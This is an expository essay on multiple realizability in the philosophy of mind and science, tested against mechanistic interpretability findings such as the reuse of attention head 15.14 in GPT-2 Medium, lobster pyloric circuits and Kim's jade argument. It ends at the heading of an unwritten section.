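# Multiple realizability and when two computations count as the same

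## The question and the concepts it needs

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different kinds of states can carry out the same function. The state that carries out a function on a given occasion is called its realizer. Hilary Putnam brought the thesis into the philosophy of mind in 1967, when he argued that animals with very different brains can all be in pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that humans remember by means of the hippocampus and bees by means of their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. Anyone who counts both as memory relies on some standard for when two different states perform the same function. Philosophers of mind have looked for that standard in a state's causes and effects, philosophers of science in the mechanism behind them, and computer scientists in what happens when someone alters the state. Some doubt that there is a single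 standard.

The question now also arises inside artificial neural networks, often about what one network does at two different times. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, gave two sorts of text to GPT-2 Medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In an example of the first, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, the text stops after Robert "gave a ring to", and the correct next word is "Matthew". In an example of the second, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter lie on a table, and the correct answer to a question about the pencil's colour is "blue". The model contains several hundred attention heads, small parts that carry information from one place in a text to another. One of them, head 14 in layer 15 (15.14 for short), helps with the last step in both tasks. It takes information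 from a word in the text, a name in one task and a colour in the other, and raises the score of that word as the next word.

We can describe head 15.14 as doing one job in both tasks, copying, or as doing two, naming recipients and naming colours. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so we need a further reason to say that it does one thing. Being active in both tasks is not enough. Three other heads help with the ring by steering the model away from "Robert". They are also active on the pencil question, but there they do slight harm. When the researchers overwrote their output, the margin in favour of the right colour grew by around 1 to 3%.

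### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model turns each word or word fragment of a text into such a list, passes the lists through a series of stages called layers, and ends with a score for every word that might come next. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay fixed and determine how each layer combines its inputs. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes, and they change with each text. Head 15.14 is the same part of the model on every run, with the same weights, but its activations on the ring text and the pencil text are different lists of numbers.

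In transformers such as GPT-2, each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block consists of several heads side by side. For each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it. It then adds information from the heavily weighted positions, which it is said to "attend" to, to the current one. The MLP block works on each position separately. In lecture slides, Pavlick (2024) describes its contribution as information from training that the text does not contain.

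Heads and MLP blocks are convenient units, but they may not be the right ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that such structural parts often don't correspond to meaningful roles. Individual neurons and directions in activation space are rival candidates, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the confused terminology to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The choice of unit can determine whether two tasks appear to share anything. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two tasks that rely on different information inside the same head still share that head.

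A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that researchers think produces some behaviour. In the circuit for the ring text, some heads detect that a name occurs twice, and "inhibition heads" use this information to make later heads attend less to the repeated name. "Mover heads", including 15.14, then copy the remaining name.

Researchers find such circuits by intervening on activations. They pause the calculation partway, overwrite a value and let the calculation continue. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists several options for the new value: zero, an average over many inputs, the old value with random noise added, or the value that the same part takes on a different input. Suppose a second text is identical to the ring text except that Matthew gives the ring, so the answer should be "Robert". An experimenter runs the model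 on this second text but inserts one head's output from the original. If the model's preference moves towards "Matthew", that head's output affects the answer. Swaps of this kind are called interchange interventions, and the causal abstraction view relies on them.

### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a mapping from arguments to values, and a physical system can compute one. According to Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, a system adds if some mapping assigns numbers to its physical states such that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* always causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. This definition doesn't specify what the system is made of or what the sums are for, so very different activities can involve computing the same function. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan considers a theory on which the brain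 guides a hand to an object by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. A mariner who knows the way from the home port to the ship, and from the port to a buried treasure, can set a course by the same subtraction. A mathematical description can also be complete but explain little. One could in principle write a whole language model as a single enormous function, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls such a description, on its own, useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

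Biologists use "function" in a different sense when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood. On the account that the philosopher Robert Cummins gave in 1975, a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. This role depends on the capacity being considered, so the heart is a pump relative to circulation and a noise maker relative to the sounds a doctor listens for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Cummins held that nothing objective makes one of these the genuine function.

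A causal role has an input side and an output side. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses the neuroscience terms receptive field (what a unit responds to) and projective field (what it affects), and notes that most methods for interpreting networks capture only the receptive field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also prefers descriptions that cover both. Both are needed to describe the inhibition heads. On the pencil question, one of these heads attends strongly to the colour words, which is sensible, but its output does not affect the mover heads the way it does on the ring text.

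Function can also mean purpose, and something with a purpose can fail to fulfill it. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, gives the example of a heart that pumps at random intervals. The heart is malfunctioning, even though the causal roles of its parts fully explain the irregular beat. The parts of the water cycle have causal roles but no purpose, so nothing that happens to the cycle counts as a malfunction. Many philosophers of biology ground purposes in natural selection. On their view, the purpose of hearts is to pump because hearts were selected for pumping. Cummins rejected the idea of malfunction. On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so.

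The two views would describe the inhibition heads differently. If those heads are for steering the model away from wrong answers, they have the same function in both tasks and fail at it in one. If function is causal role, they have a function on the ring text that they lack on the pencil text. Research on circuits mostly describes causal roles, because interventions measure these, though words like "job" and "helps" can easily suggest purposes too.

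### Types, tokens and realizers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* gives two correct counts of the words in Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose", three and ten. The line has three word types, the general sorts, and each printed copy has ten tokens, the particular instances. (Engineers also use "token" differently, for a piece of text that a language model processes.) The activation of head 15.14 during one run on one text is a token in the philosopher's sense. When we ask about sameness of function, we are asking which of these tokens belong to the same type.

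Realization links the two ways of sorting. A corkscrew is anything that opens bottles by lifting the cork. Coelho Mollo notes that corkscrews can differ in material (plastic or metal) and in how they work, since a winged corkscrew has a different causal organisation from a bare screw with a handle. By contrast, "sapphire scratcher" has a single kind of realizer because, according to Coelho Mollo, only diamond is hard enough to scratch sapphire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes multiple *realization*, where realizers of different kinds actually exist, from multiple *realizability*, where they merely could. The possibility is enough for some arguments in metaphysics, but claims about what a particular brain or network is doing need actual cases.

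Whether two realizers differ in kind depends on the grain of the description, meaning how detailed it is. At the finest grain, hardly any two activations are alike. For example, head 15.14 produces different numbers for "Matthew" and "Susan". At the coarsest grain, every attention head does the same thing, since they all move information. Neither extreme is useful, and much of the dispute over multiple realization is about which grain between them to use.

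### Four possible cases

For two internal states, on two inputs or in two tasks, there are four possibilities.

| | Same function | Different function |
|---|---|---|
| **Same activation** | One state, one job | Reuse: one state serves different jobs |
| **Different activations** | Multiple realization: unlike states do one job | Unlike states, unlike jobs |

Multiple realizability concerns the lower left cell. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) provides a likely example in its study of how models keep track of objects in labelled boxes. The text may describe what a box contains or report that someone put an object in it. Largely different attention heads link the object to its box in each case, but exchanging activations between the two circuits worked better for these heads than for any other group, which suggests that they perform similar functions.

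Reuse belongs in the upper right. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) further trained models on small logic puzzles, then made an identical change to one head's output in two contexts. A later head responded about one and a half times as strongly when the fact in question could affect the answer as when it could not.

Researchers often use "reuse" more loosely, for any case in which two tasks involve the same *component*. Such cases need care when placed in the table. Head 15.14, for example, is one component with two different activations. Someone who counts copying as a single function will put it in the lower left cell, as two realizers of one function. Someone who counts naming a recipient and naming a colour as two functions will say that one component serves both functions. The experimental results are the same on either reading.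 The readings differ in grain, which researchers have to fix separately for states and for functions.

Putnam compared different systems, such as a human and an octopus. Merullo and colleagues do the same when they find in GPT-2 Medium a circuit that earlier researchers had described in the smaller GPT-2 Small. The ring and the pencil call for a comparison across inputs within one system. In 1993 the philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that mental states might be multiply realizable even in one individual at a single moment. To compare two systems, researchers must first propose which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Within one network the parts are already matched, so an experimenter can move an activation straight from one run into another. This is convenient, but it also makes it tempting to infer that a part does the same job in both runs.

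### Levels of description

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to describe a system that processes information. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes how that procedure is physically realized. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. In a neural network, the implementation level consists of multiplications by the model's weights, carried out on computer chips. Engineers know essentially everything about this level, and the open questions concern the other two.

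Marr's levels help locate disagreements about whether two computations are the same, but they do not settle them. At the computational level, the ring and pencil tasks differ because the correct answer is the person who is not the giver in the first and the colour of a named object in the second. At the algorithmic level, Merullo and colleagues find that the model follows the same outline in both tasks. It detects that a word has occurred twice ("Robert" or "pencil") and uses the repetition to decide what to copy. But the second "Robert" marks a word to avoid, while the second "pencil" marks a place to look, so a slightly more detailed description of the algorithm separates the tasks again.

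### Explanations and the inputs behind them

A distribution of inputs is a range of possible inputs together with the probability of each. Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 texts like the pencil example. The objects came from 17 classes and the colours from a list of eight. No colour occurred twice in a text, and every text included one worked example. A text about a table with two green objects is outside that distribution, as is a question about colour in the middle of a long story.

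Evidence about how a network works always comes from some such range of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this into their definition of a faithful explanation, under which the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer must closely match the model's own for inputs from a stated distribution. The restriction matters because two different computations can agree on some inputs. Addition and multiplication give the same result for 0 and 0 and for 2 and 2, so someone who tried only those pairs could mistake a multiplier for an adder.

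People nevertheless want to apply explanations to new cases, especially when they hope to show that a model will behave safely on inputs nobody has tried. But a model can behave well on new inputs even if the old explanation no longer applies. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow format of text, although models can handle many formats. When a model succeeds on a new format, it may be using the same components in the same way, the same components in a different way, or different components. The explanation of the original circuit applies unchanged only if both the components and their roles are the same. If the model uses different components, a description of the algorithm may still be correct, but every claim about particular heads will be wrong. If the same components now work differently, a researcher who checks only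 which heads are active will not notice the change.

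## The functional view: states with the same role are the same kind

Functionalism, the oldest modern answer, holds that a state counts as a pain or a memory because of what causes it and what it causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of pain, injury causes the state, and the state causes the belief that one is in pain, a wish for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the wound. On this view, any internal state with these causes and effects is pain, whatever it is made of. Philosophers developed functionalism in the 1960s and 1970s as an alternative to the mind-brain identity theory, which equates each type of mental state with a type of brain state.

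### Putnam's argument from the octopus

An identity theorist holds that pain is a brain state in the way that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, accepts that this claim makes sense and could be true, but argues that the evidence is against it:

1. If pain is a brain state, then there is one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.
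2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, and creatures on other planets may feel it too.
3. The brains of these creatures very probably have no such state in common.
4. So pain is very probably not a brain state.

Putnam accepts that premise 3 may be false. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and still ended up with almost the same structure. Evolution may likewise have produced the same physical state for pain in every creature that feels it. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so the same would have to be true of all of them. If even one mental state, such as hunger, has different physical bases in mammals and octopuses, Putnam writes, "the brain-state theory has collapsed". An identity theorist could still define "the mammal state or the octopus state" as a single physical state, but Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc.

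The case for functional states starts from how we recognise mental states in animals. We call an animal thirsty only if it seems to be trying to drink and stops once it has had enough. Any two animals we call thirsty therefore have a roughly similar organisation, but we have much less reason to expect similar chemistry. Putnam admits that the similarity comes partly from how we identify thirst.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave three kinds of evidence for premise 3. After an early brain injury, right-handed people can develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left. Unrelated species under similar pressures may evolve similar psychologies with different physiologies, just as they evolve similar body shapes. And whatever physiology accompanies an organism's psychology, engineers could probably build a machine with the same psychology but without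 that physiology. The first kind of evidence comes closest to addressing whether one system can realize the same state in different ways at different times. In 1993 the philosopher Ronald Endicott added that different structures in one person's brain can come to serve the same function because of damage, development or changing task demands.

Block and Fodor also have a better objection than Putnam's to defining a mental state by a list of physical states. Suppose that some brain state realizes pain at one time and hunger at another. It would have to be on both lists, so anyone in that state would count as being in pain and hungry at once. Similarly, a list of the neural network activations that carry out a function cannot define that function if any of them carries out a different function elsewhere.

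### Roles as entries in a machine table

To say exactly what a role is, Putnam borrowed the machine table from the theory of computation. It specifies, for every state of a machine and every input, what the machine does and which state it goes into next. A turnstile with two states has this table:

| | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes the arm |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | Release the arm; go to state 2 | Hold the arm; stay in state 1 |
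| **State 2** | Return the coin; stay in state 2 | Let the person through; go to state 1 |

We would call state 1 "locked", but nothing in the table refers to bolts or any other hardware. State 1 could be a steel pin in a slot or an electric charge in a chip. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes such states as "implicitly defined" by the table, which explicitly specifies only inputs and outputs. The philosopher David Lewis found a way to define states like this from theories written in ordinary sentences, by replacing the name of each state with a variable. A turnstile is then locked if there are two states X and Y such that it is now in X, a coin takes it from X to Y, a push takes it from Y back to X, and so on through the table. The definition is not circular, because the word "locked" does not appear in it.

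Putnam's own tables contain probabilities, since organisms don't always respond in the same way. He uses "Description" to mean a true statement that a system has states related as in a given table. His hypothesis is that a creature can feel pain if it has a Description of the right kind, and that it is in pain when it receives certain inputs, normally from organs that signal damage. He never fully specified the right kind of Description, but he said it should include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. Because only the pattern of relations matters, a body joined to an immaterial soul could also satisfy the hypothesis.

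### Laws about money

Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. His best-known example is Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other.

Suppose we want to reduce a law of economics, "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations", to physics. On the account of reduction that Fodor attacks, we need a physical law, "P₁ situations bring about P₂ situations", and two "bridge" laws, which state that something is S₁ exactly when it is P₁, and S₂ exactly when it is P₂. But no natural physical category matches monetary exchange. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills or signatures on checks, and a bridge law would also have to cover every currency that people could have used but never did.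 A physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". Fodor accepts that each payment is a physical event, but he writes that what is interesting about payments is "surely not their commonalities under physical description".

Fodor uses an example to argue that the long list cannot itself be part of a physical law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and that friction produces heat. It does not follow that there is a law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat. The combined statement is true, but it groups unrelated things. Fodor concedes that this argument relies on notions of "law" and "natural kind" that he can define only in terms of each other.

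His account also explains why the laws of psychology or economics have exceptions. Suppose five physical states can realize a craving, and physical laws connect only four of them to states that realize reaching for food. A person in the fifth state has the craving but doesn't reach, so the psychological law fails even though no physical law does. When a function has several realizers, then, we should expect a generalization about the function to fail for some of them, and we have to look at the realizers to find out which.

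In 1984 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example that shows what we would lose without the higher-level description. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be 1. The prediction relies on what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends. Nerves and muscles can realize each of these in countless ways, so someone who followed only the nerves and muscles would miss what the cases have in common.

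### When a functional category is a kind

Not every functional category is useful to science. In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf gives the example of things that a feather can knock over, a category no science studies. Functionalists therefore need to explain how categories like this differ from memory or money. Weiskopf also responds to Jaegwon Kim and Lawrence Shapiro, who argue that realizers with different causal powers do not form a single kind.

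The main example is lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated cell in the eye dampens the signals of its neighbours, sharpening edges. Horseshoe crabs do this with a nearly random tangle of nerve fibres and the chemical messenger histamine. Mammals do it with cells in orderly layers, a different messenger (GABA) and direct electrical connections. The crab's mechanism could not be expected to work in a mammal's eye. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that inhibit laterally with no chemical messengers at all. Both crabs and mammals perceive Mach bands, illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a brightness gradient, and the standard explanation is lateral inhibition. Weiskopf notes that this explanation may turn out to be wrong, but even then, very different mechanisms would still be performing lateral inhibition.

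On Weiskopf's account, a functional category is a kind if it keeps proving useful in well-supported models of what organisms can do. Short-term memory buffers are an example. Neurons can hold information by firing in a cycle, and a computer can hold it by refreshing a pattern in its registers. Buffers are part of many successful models of human and animal thought, even though there may be few interesting truths about all buffers. Functional models also yield predictions that don't depend on how the functions are physically carried out. For example, many psychologists think that infants and animals represent quantity on a rough internal scale, on which two numbers are easier to tell apart the larger their ratio. Infants do notice a change from 8 dots to 16 but not from 8 to 10, and rats that must press a button a set number of times are less accurate for larger numbers.

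This replaces Fodor's test of whether a category appears in laws with a test of whether it appears in good models. The new test suits psychology and neuroscience better, since they have few laws. It also makes being a kind a matter of degree, because a category can be useful in more or fewer models.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Philosophers disagree about how common multiple realization is. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, judge the evidence for it to be much weaker than Fodor assumed. The best biological evidence against their view comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order about every second and a half.

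Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely a nervous system must set its parts to produce this rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit of three neurons with seven inhibitory connections (synapses). Three of the synapses could take six different strengths and the other four could take five, from no effect to nearly complete control of the receiving cell. They also used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. They ran all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

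| Circuits | Number | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| "Pyloric-like": bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| "Pyloric": 15 features of the rhythm also within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The range for each feature was the lobsters' average plus or minus two standard deviations. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among the 452,516 circuits that passed. So did the full range of strengths for every synapse but one, which was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Some circuits lacked certain synapses, so they differed in wiring as well as in settings. Prinz and colleagues then picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and looked for circuits within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 circuits respectively, and even within these groups most synapses varied over the whole range.

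Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures, or different settings of one structure, produce much the same output. It differs from redundancy, in which several copies of the same part back each other up. A more recent study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found a similar spread in another set of model circuits. Their rhythms were alike, but seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

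These results are about models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations is the right tool for learning how real circuits are built. Measurements on animals give some independent support. The density of ion channels in the same identified neuron differs severalfold between animals. Weiskopf describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one living neuron of a pyloric circuit with an electronic one and could still get the circuit to produce its normal pattern.

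A more serious limit, for the question of sameness, is that the simulations tested each circuit under one set of conditions. In a living animal, chemicals called neuromodulators make the ganglion produce many different patterns. Prinz and colleagues note that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to behave properly under modulation. Two circuits that produced the same rhythm in the simulations could respond differently to the same neuromodulator, in which case they would not have the same causal role.

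### Why the details can drop out

The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman asks why the realizers of a function behave alike if they have so little in common, and he bases his answer on universality in physics. Near a critical temperature *T*c, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks in proportion to (*T*c − *T*)^β, where *T* is the temperature and β is about 0.33. The magnetization of some magnets shrinks with the same exponent, although magnets and fluids have very different parts.

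Physicists explain this with a method called the renormalization group. They group neighbouring particles into blocks, describe each block by a single average value, work out how the blocks affect one another, and repeat with larger blocks. Each round changes the numbers in the description, and some of them, which represent details of the original material, shrink towards zero. Descriptions that began very differently end up at the same point, which determines the exponent. Batterman holds that the calculation shows *why* the details don't matter, which a complete microscopic account of one fluid would not do. He also thinks it counts against reducing the higher-level theory to the lower one. Franklin, who calls universality a paradigm case of multiple realizability in physics, agrees that the renormalization group gives the best explanation but argues that the explanation is itself reducible.

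The lobster circuits need a different explanation, because their details do not cancel out. Four fifths of the simulated circuits failed even the looser test. The combination of details matters, because a change in one synapse can make up for a change in another. Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals may adjust their circuits towards a target rhythm. *Autonomy generalised* offers a definition that fits both cases. Lower-level details can matter in general and still become irrelevant once the higher-level facts are given. Synapse strengths determine whether a lobster has a working rhythm, but someone who already knows the rhythm learns little more from them about what the stomach will do.

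### Neural networks as realizers

Putnam and Fodor had to imagine most of their artificial minds. McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that deep neural networks are the most plausible examples so far of human psychological capacities realised in a different material. They cite networks that recognise speech and music or process language. They don't claim to have proved that any network has the same capacity as a person. Proving that would require comparing a particular network with a particular human capacity in detail.

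An identity theorist could respond by widening "brain state" to cover artificial networks. McGrath and Russin reply that brain states would then be identified by their function alone, as Putnam and Fodor had proposed.

McGrath and Russin mainly argue that multiple realizability, even if it is true, supports the claim that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds, but not the claim that we can learn nothing about psychological kinds by studying their realizers. Many functionalists had inferred from multiple realizability that psychologists can ignore the brain, much as a programmer can ignore the hardware. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used similar reasoning to set aside neural networks as, at best, "mere" implementations of the symbolic processes that psychologists study. McGrath and Russin give the example of a person who has to work out the rules of chess by watching games.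 Chess pieces can be made of anything, even coconuts, but if the eight pieces in the front row all have the same shape, that is a good clue that they all move in the same way.

This seems right, and it matters for research on circuits. The functional view defines what makes two states the same, but it doesn't specify how to find out whether they are. A functionalist therefore has good reason to look inside a network, as long as they treat physical similarities and differences only as clues to whether two states are the same.

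### Two activations with one role

Fodor wrote that different neurological structures might serve identical psychological functions "across times or across organisms". The same reasoning applies to a network that processes two different inputs. Two activations perform the same function if and only if they have the same causes and effects, regardless of whether their numbers match.

A role also includes what would happen in cases we don't observe. A second turnstile might work like the first but keep any extra coin instead of returning it. Visitors who always insert one coin and then push once would never notice the difference, because they never try the cell of the table where the two turnstiles differ. Likewise, two activations may have the same effects in every text researchers try and still differ in role.

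The main difficulty for this view is that we can describe roles as broadly or as narrowly as we like. Block and Fodor raised it against Putnam's machine tables. If you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe and someone else is most likely to say "darn", your tables differ, and the two of you are not in the same state. A difference in one state can also make other states differ. The two turnstiles have different second states, since one returns the extra coin and the other keeps it. Their first states respond to coins and pushes in the same way, but a coin takes each turnstile into a different second state, so the first states count as different too. In general, if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, two machines that differ in one state have no states in common. Block and Fodor conclude that sameness of machine-table state is far too strict a standard for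 psychology. Their objection does not refute functionalism in general, but it leaves functionalists without a rule for which differences to ignore.

Weiskopf answers that whether two systems share a function depends on what we want to explain. Lateral inhibition in an animal's eyes is enough to explain why it sees Mach bands at all. To explain why the bands have a particular width, we need the exact form of inhibition in that species, and at that level of detail crabs and mammals no longer share a function. Weiskopf accepts that there is therefore no single functional level, only a series of more and less abstract descriptions, each with its own kinds.

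We can apply the same answer to head 15.14 in GPT-2 Medium. Saying that the head copies is enough to explain why the answers to the ring text and the pencil text are both words from the text. To predict what happens when someone disables the inhibition heads, we need a narrower description that includes how earlier parts of the model single out the word. Under that description, the head's activations on the two texts no longer share a role.

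At its broadest, the functional standard rules nothing out. Putnam remarked in 1967 that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description, and Block and Fodor credit him with the simplest example, a machine with one state that it never leaves. Any object is such a machine if we count nothing as a change. Putnam later went further and argued that every ordinary physical system realizes every finite automaton. If so, shared functional organization is far too easy to find.

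## The mechanistic view: differences in how a job is done divide the kind

The mechanistic view makes the functional standard stricter by considering how a state does its job as well as which job it does. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activity produces some result. On this view, two states belong to one kind only if the same sort of mechanism is at work in both. Philosophers who hold this view can accept that creatures with very different brains feel pain, but they deny that "pain" then names a single scientific kind, one where findings about some members apply to the rest.

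### Jade

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) argues for this with the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once took it for one. Suppose that geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green. This looks like excellent evidence that the next piece will be green. Then they learn from their records that every piece was jadeite. Although every sample was green jade, the evidence now supports only "jadeite is green" and has no bearing on nephrite.

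A generalization is projectible if the cases we have observed give us reason to expect the same of the next one. Some true generalizations are not. Everyone in a room may happen to be a first-born or an only child, and we can establish this by asking them all, but the first ten answers are no guide to the eleventh. Kim also gives a short argument that categories joined by "or" cannot all be projectible:

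1. We observe many Fs that are G, so "all Fs are G" is well confirmed.
2. The same observations fit "everything that is F or H is G", whatever H may be. If all such categories were projectible, this would be well confirmed too.
3. But it implies "all Hs are G".
4. So we would have confirmed a claim about Hs without looking at a single one.

If F is "emerald", G is "green" and H is "ripe tomato", a drawer of emeralds would confirm that ripe tomatoes are green.

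One could object that any category can be split this way, but Kim replies that a split causes trouble only when the parts differ in the respects that matter. We can still generalize that emeralds are green, because we believe African and non-African emeralds are alike in those respects. So we need to know something about what explains a property before we can tell which generalizations about it are projectible. For minerals, the explanation usually lies in their microstructure.

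Kim thinks that pain, like jade, is not a single kind. If sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, that is because of how human brains are wired, so we have no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains are wired differently. Kim also uses a premise of Fodor's argument for the independence of psychology against its conclusion. Fodor held that a long list of unlike physical states cannot be part of a law. Kim replies that if a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the listed states, it is hard to see why "pain" should be any better suited to laws than the list. Kim concludes that there can be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptile pain, each explained by the relevant physiology, but no unified science of pain.

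A second argument, based on causal powers (what a thing can bring about), reaches the same conclusion. Kim assumes that science groups things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the powers of the physical state that realizes it. If the realizers differ in their powers, the pains do too, so the pains do not form one kind. Kim writes that denying the second assumption means accepting powers that "magically emerge" at a higher level.

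### From tested inputs to untested ones

Kim mostly compares species, but he allows that the physical basis of a mental state could change within one organism, and that one system could have alternative mechanisms for the same function. So his argument also applies to a single neural network. The language models described earlier track objects in boxes with largely different attention heads, depending on whether a text describes a box's contents or reports an action. If researchers tested such a model on 10,000 texts that describe contents and found that it could track eight boxes at once, its successes would all be successes at tracking objects, just as the jadeite samples were all jade. But they would be weak evidence about texts that report actions, because the model uses largely different heads for those.

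The argument is only about what the evidence supports. Nephrite may also be green, and the other heads may also handle eight boxes, but another 10,000 descriptive texts would hardly help us find out. We would need to test the other sort of text, or have some reason to think that the two sets of heads are alike in whatever limits the number of boxes. Even a shared mechanism would not guarantee that the result carries over, just as a kitchen scale that can weigh one kilogram may break under fifty, although it uses the same spring for both.

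Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, argues that living things will almost inevitably have different mechanisms for the same function, because natural selection favours structures for their effects and does not favour one structure over another with the same effects. Biologists could once say that all genes are made of DNA, but then they discovered retroviruses, whose genes are made of RNA, and prions, proteins that pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Training a neural network is similar, since it mostly rewards the network for its outputs. If two mechanisms give equally good outputs on the training texts, the score alone does not favour either of them, or favour using the same one throughout.

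### Shapiro's corkscrews

In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro put a related objection as a dilemma. Any two corkscrews either differ in the properties that enable them to pull corks or do not. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not differ in these properties, so they pull corks in the same way and there is no multiple realization. A waiter's corkscrew, which has a single lever, and a winged one, which has two toothed arms, do differ. But then they are different kinds, and Shapiro writes, in a passage that Weiskopf quotes, that "if they are different kinds then they are not the same kind". So the second pair is not one kind with two realizations either.

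The half about steel and aluminium seems right, but the other half needs a further premise, that things with different mechanisms share nothing of scientific interest beyond the function that defines them. Without it, two corkscrews could be different kinds of lever and still be the same kind of tool, just as bats and whales are different kinds of animal but both mammals. Shapiro does hold this premise about eyes. Camera eyes have a single lens and compound eyes have many small units, and he claims that the only thing we can say about eyes in general is that they are for seeing. He still finds the category useful, because comparing the two designs helps us work out which features of each matter for sight. Rosenberg objects that the category would then only group things that need explaining, and would never help to explain anything.

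Weiskopf rejects the premise. All eyes take in light from their surroundings, and this does not follow from the meaning of "eye", since some ancient thinkers believed that eyes send out rays, and some educated adults still do. Camera eyes and compound eyes can both produce Mach bands, by the lateral inhibition described above. Lateral inhibition has different realizers even within one person, because the cells responsible for it in touch differ in form and physiology from those in the retina. Weiskopf concludes that we must check case by case whether a functional category supports discoveries of this sort. "Eye" does, but "corkscrew" may not, because it is hard to think of anything true of all corkscrews that isn't already part of being one.

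This answers Shapiro but only partly answers Kim. Some findings, such as the response to a sharp contrast, carry over from one kind of retina to another, but others do not. For example, a drug that blocks the release of chemical messengers would interfere with a living retina and have no effect on a silicon one.

In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett explain how states with different realizers could still have powers in common. They reject Kim's assumption that a state has the same powers as its realizers. Their example is the potassium channel, a pore in a nerve cell that lets potassium ions through quickly and blocks other ions. The channel consists of several proteins that together form a gate and shift when the electrical charge nearby changes. No single protein can do what the channel does; the channel's power comes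 from what the proteins contribute jointly. Different proteins with different powers could in principle produce the same power together. If so, a difference in the realizers doesn't show that the realized states differ in their powers.

Kim could reply that the realizer is the whole arrangement of proteins, which does have the channel's power. But this concedes most of the point, since two unlike arrangements could share that power and differ in others. A finding that depends only on the shared power will apply to both. Heat, for example, flows from hotter things to colder ones, whatever they are made of. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, the temperature of a solid is a somewhat different quantity, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Kim's argument therefore shows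 that anyone who relies on a generalization about a multiply realized kind needs a reason to think it depends on what the realizers share, but not that such kinds are never projectible.

### The grain argument

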